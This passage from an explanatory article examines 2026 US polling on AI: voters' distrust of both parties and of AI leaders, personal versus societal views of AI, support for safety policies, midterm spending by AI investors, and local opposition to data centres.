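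One explanation is that they don't really believe it, and would give a different answer if they had to bet on it. But people may believe it and still doubt that their vote can affect the outcome, or care more about next month's rent than about a disaster with no known date.

People who want to vote on AI may not trust either party to handle it. In the ABC poll, 26 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 19 per cent the Republicans, while 49 per cent trusted neither. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 trusted neither. Voters were already dissatisfied before the summer. In March, 33 per cent thought neither party was doing a good job and 24 per cent saw no difference between them, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). Many people also doubt the government itself. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May two-thirds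 of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure proper use of AI.

Trust in the leaders of AI companies is also low, with only 24 per cent of Americans telling Quinnipiac that they had some or a lot of trust in them. This may partly explain why those leaders' warnings persuade some people and not others. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that when its researchers cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives didn't.

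Many people also benefit from the technology that worries them, such as a student who fears for her future career but is glad of AI's help with an essay. In the ABC poll, 50 per cent thought AI was good for them personally, but only 42 per cent thought it was good for society. An earlier YouGov survey found that 62 per cent of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 13 per cent of everyone else. Using AI may make people like it, but people who already like it are also more likely to use it. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that more Americans were using AI even as their opinions of it got worse.

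Lawmakers may be able to pass many AI safety rules without first convincing the public that AI might cause a catastrophe. Engagious tested six policies, including an emergency off switch for AI and stronger export controls on AI chips, and found support for them both among people who worried about catastrophic risks and among those who didn't. But supporting a rule in a survey takes little effort, and a politician loses few votes by ignoring a popular rule that hardly anyone bases their vote on.

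People with money at stake have a stronger reason to get involved, and a small group that cares intensely about one issue can have more influence than a large majority that cares more about other issues. Birnbaum reports that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the AI billionaires who put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to elect candidates friendly to AI and lobby for light regulation.

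The midterms of 3 November 2026 are a poor test of whether the public wanted tougher AI rules. Candidates in both parties were arguing about regulation, jobs and data centres, and voters had many other reasons to choose one party over the other, so even a landslide would be hard to attribute to views on AI.

Data centres are the clearest case of concern turning into political pressure. In the ABC poll, 72 per cent opposed a new one in their own community, including 58 per cent of Republicans. Opposition across the country had made construction a major issue in the elections. A data centre has an address and a planned opening date, and residents know which local officials to complain to. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons in March, they mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise.
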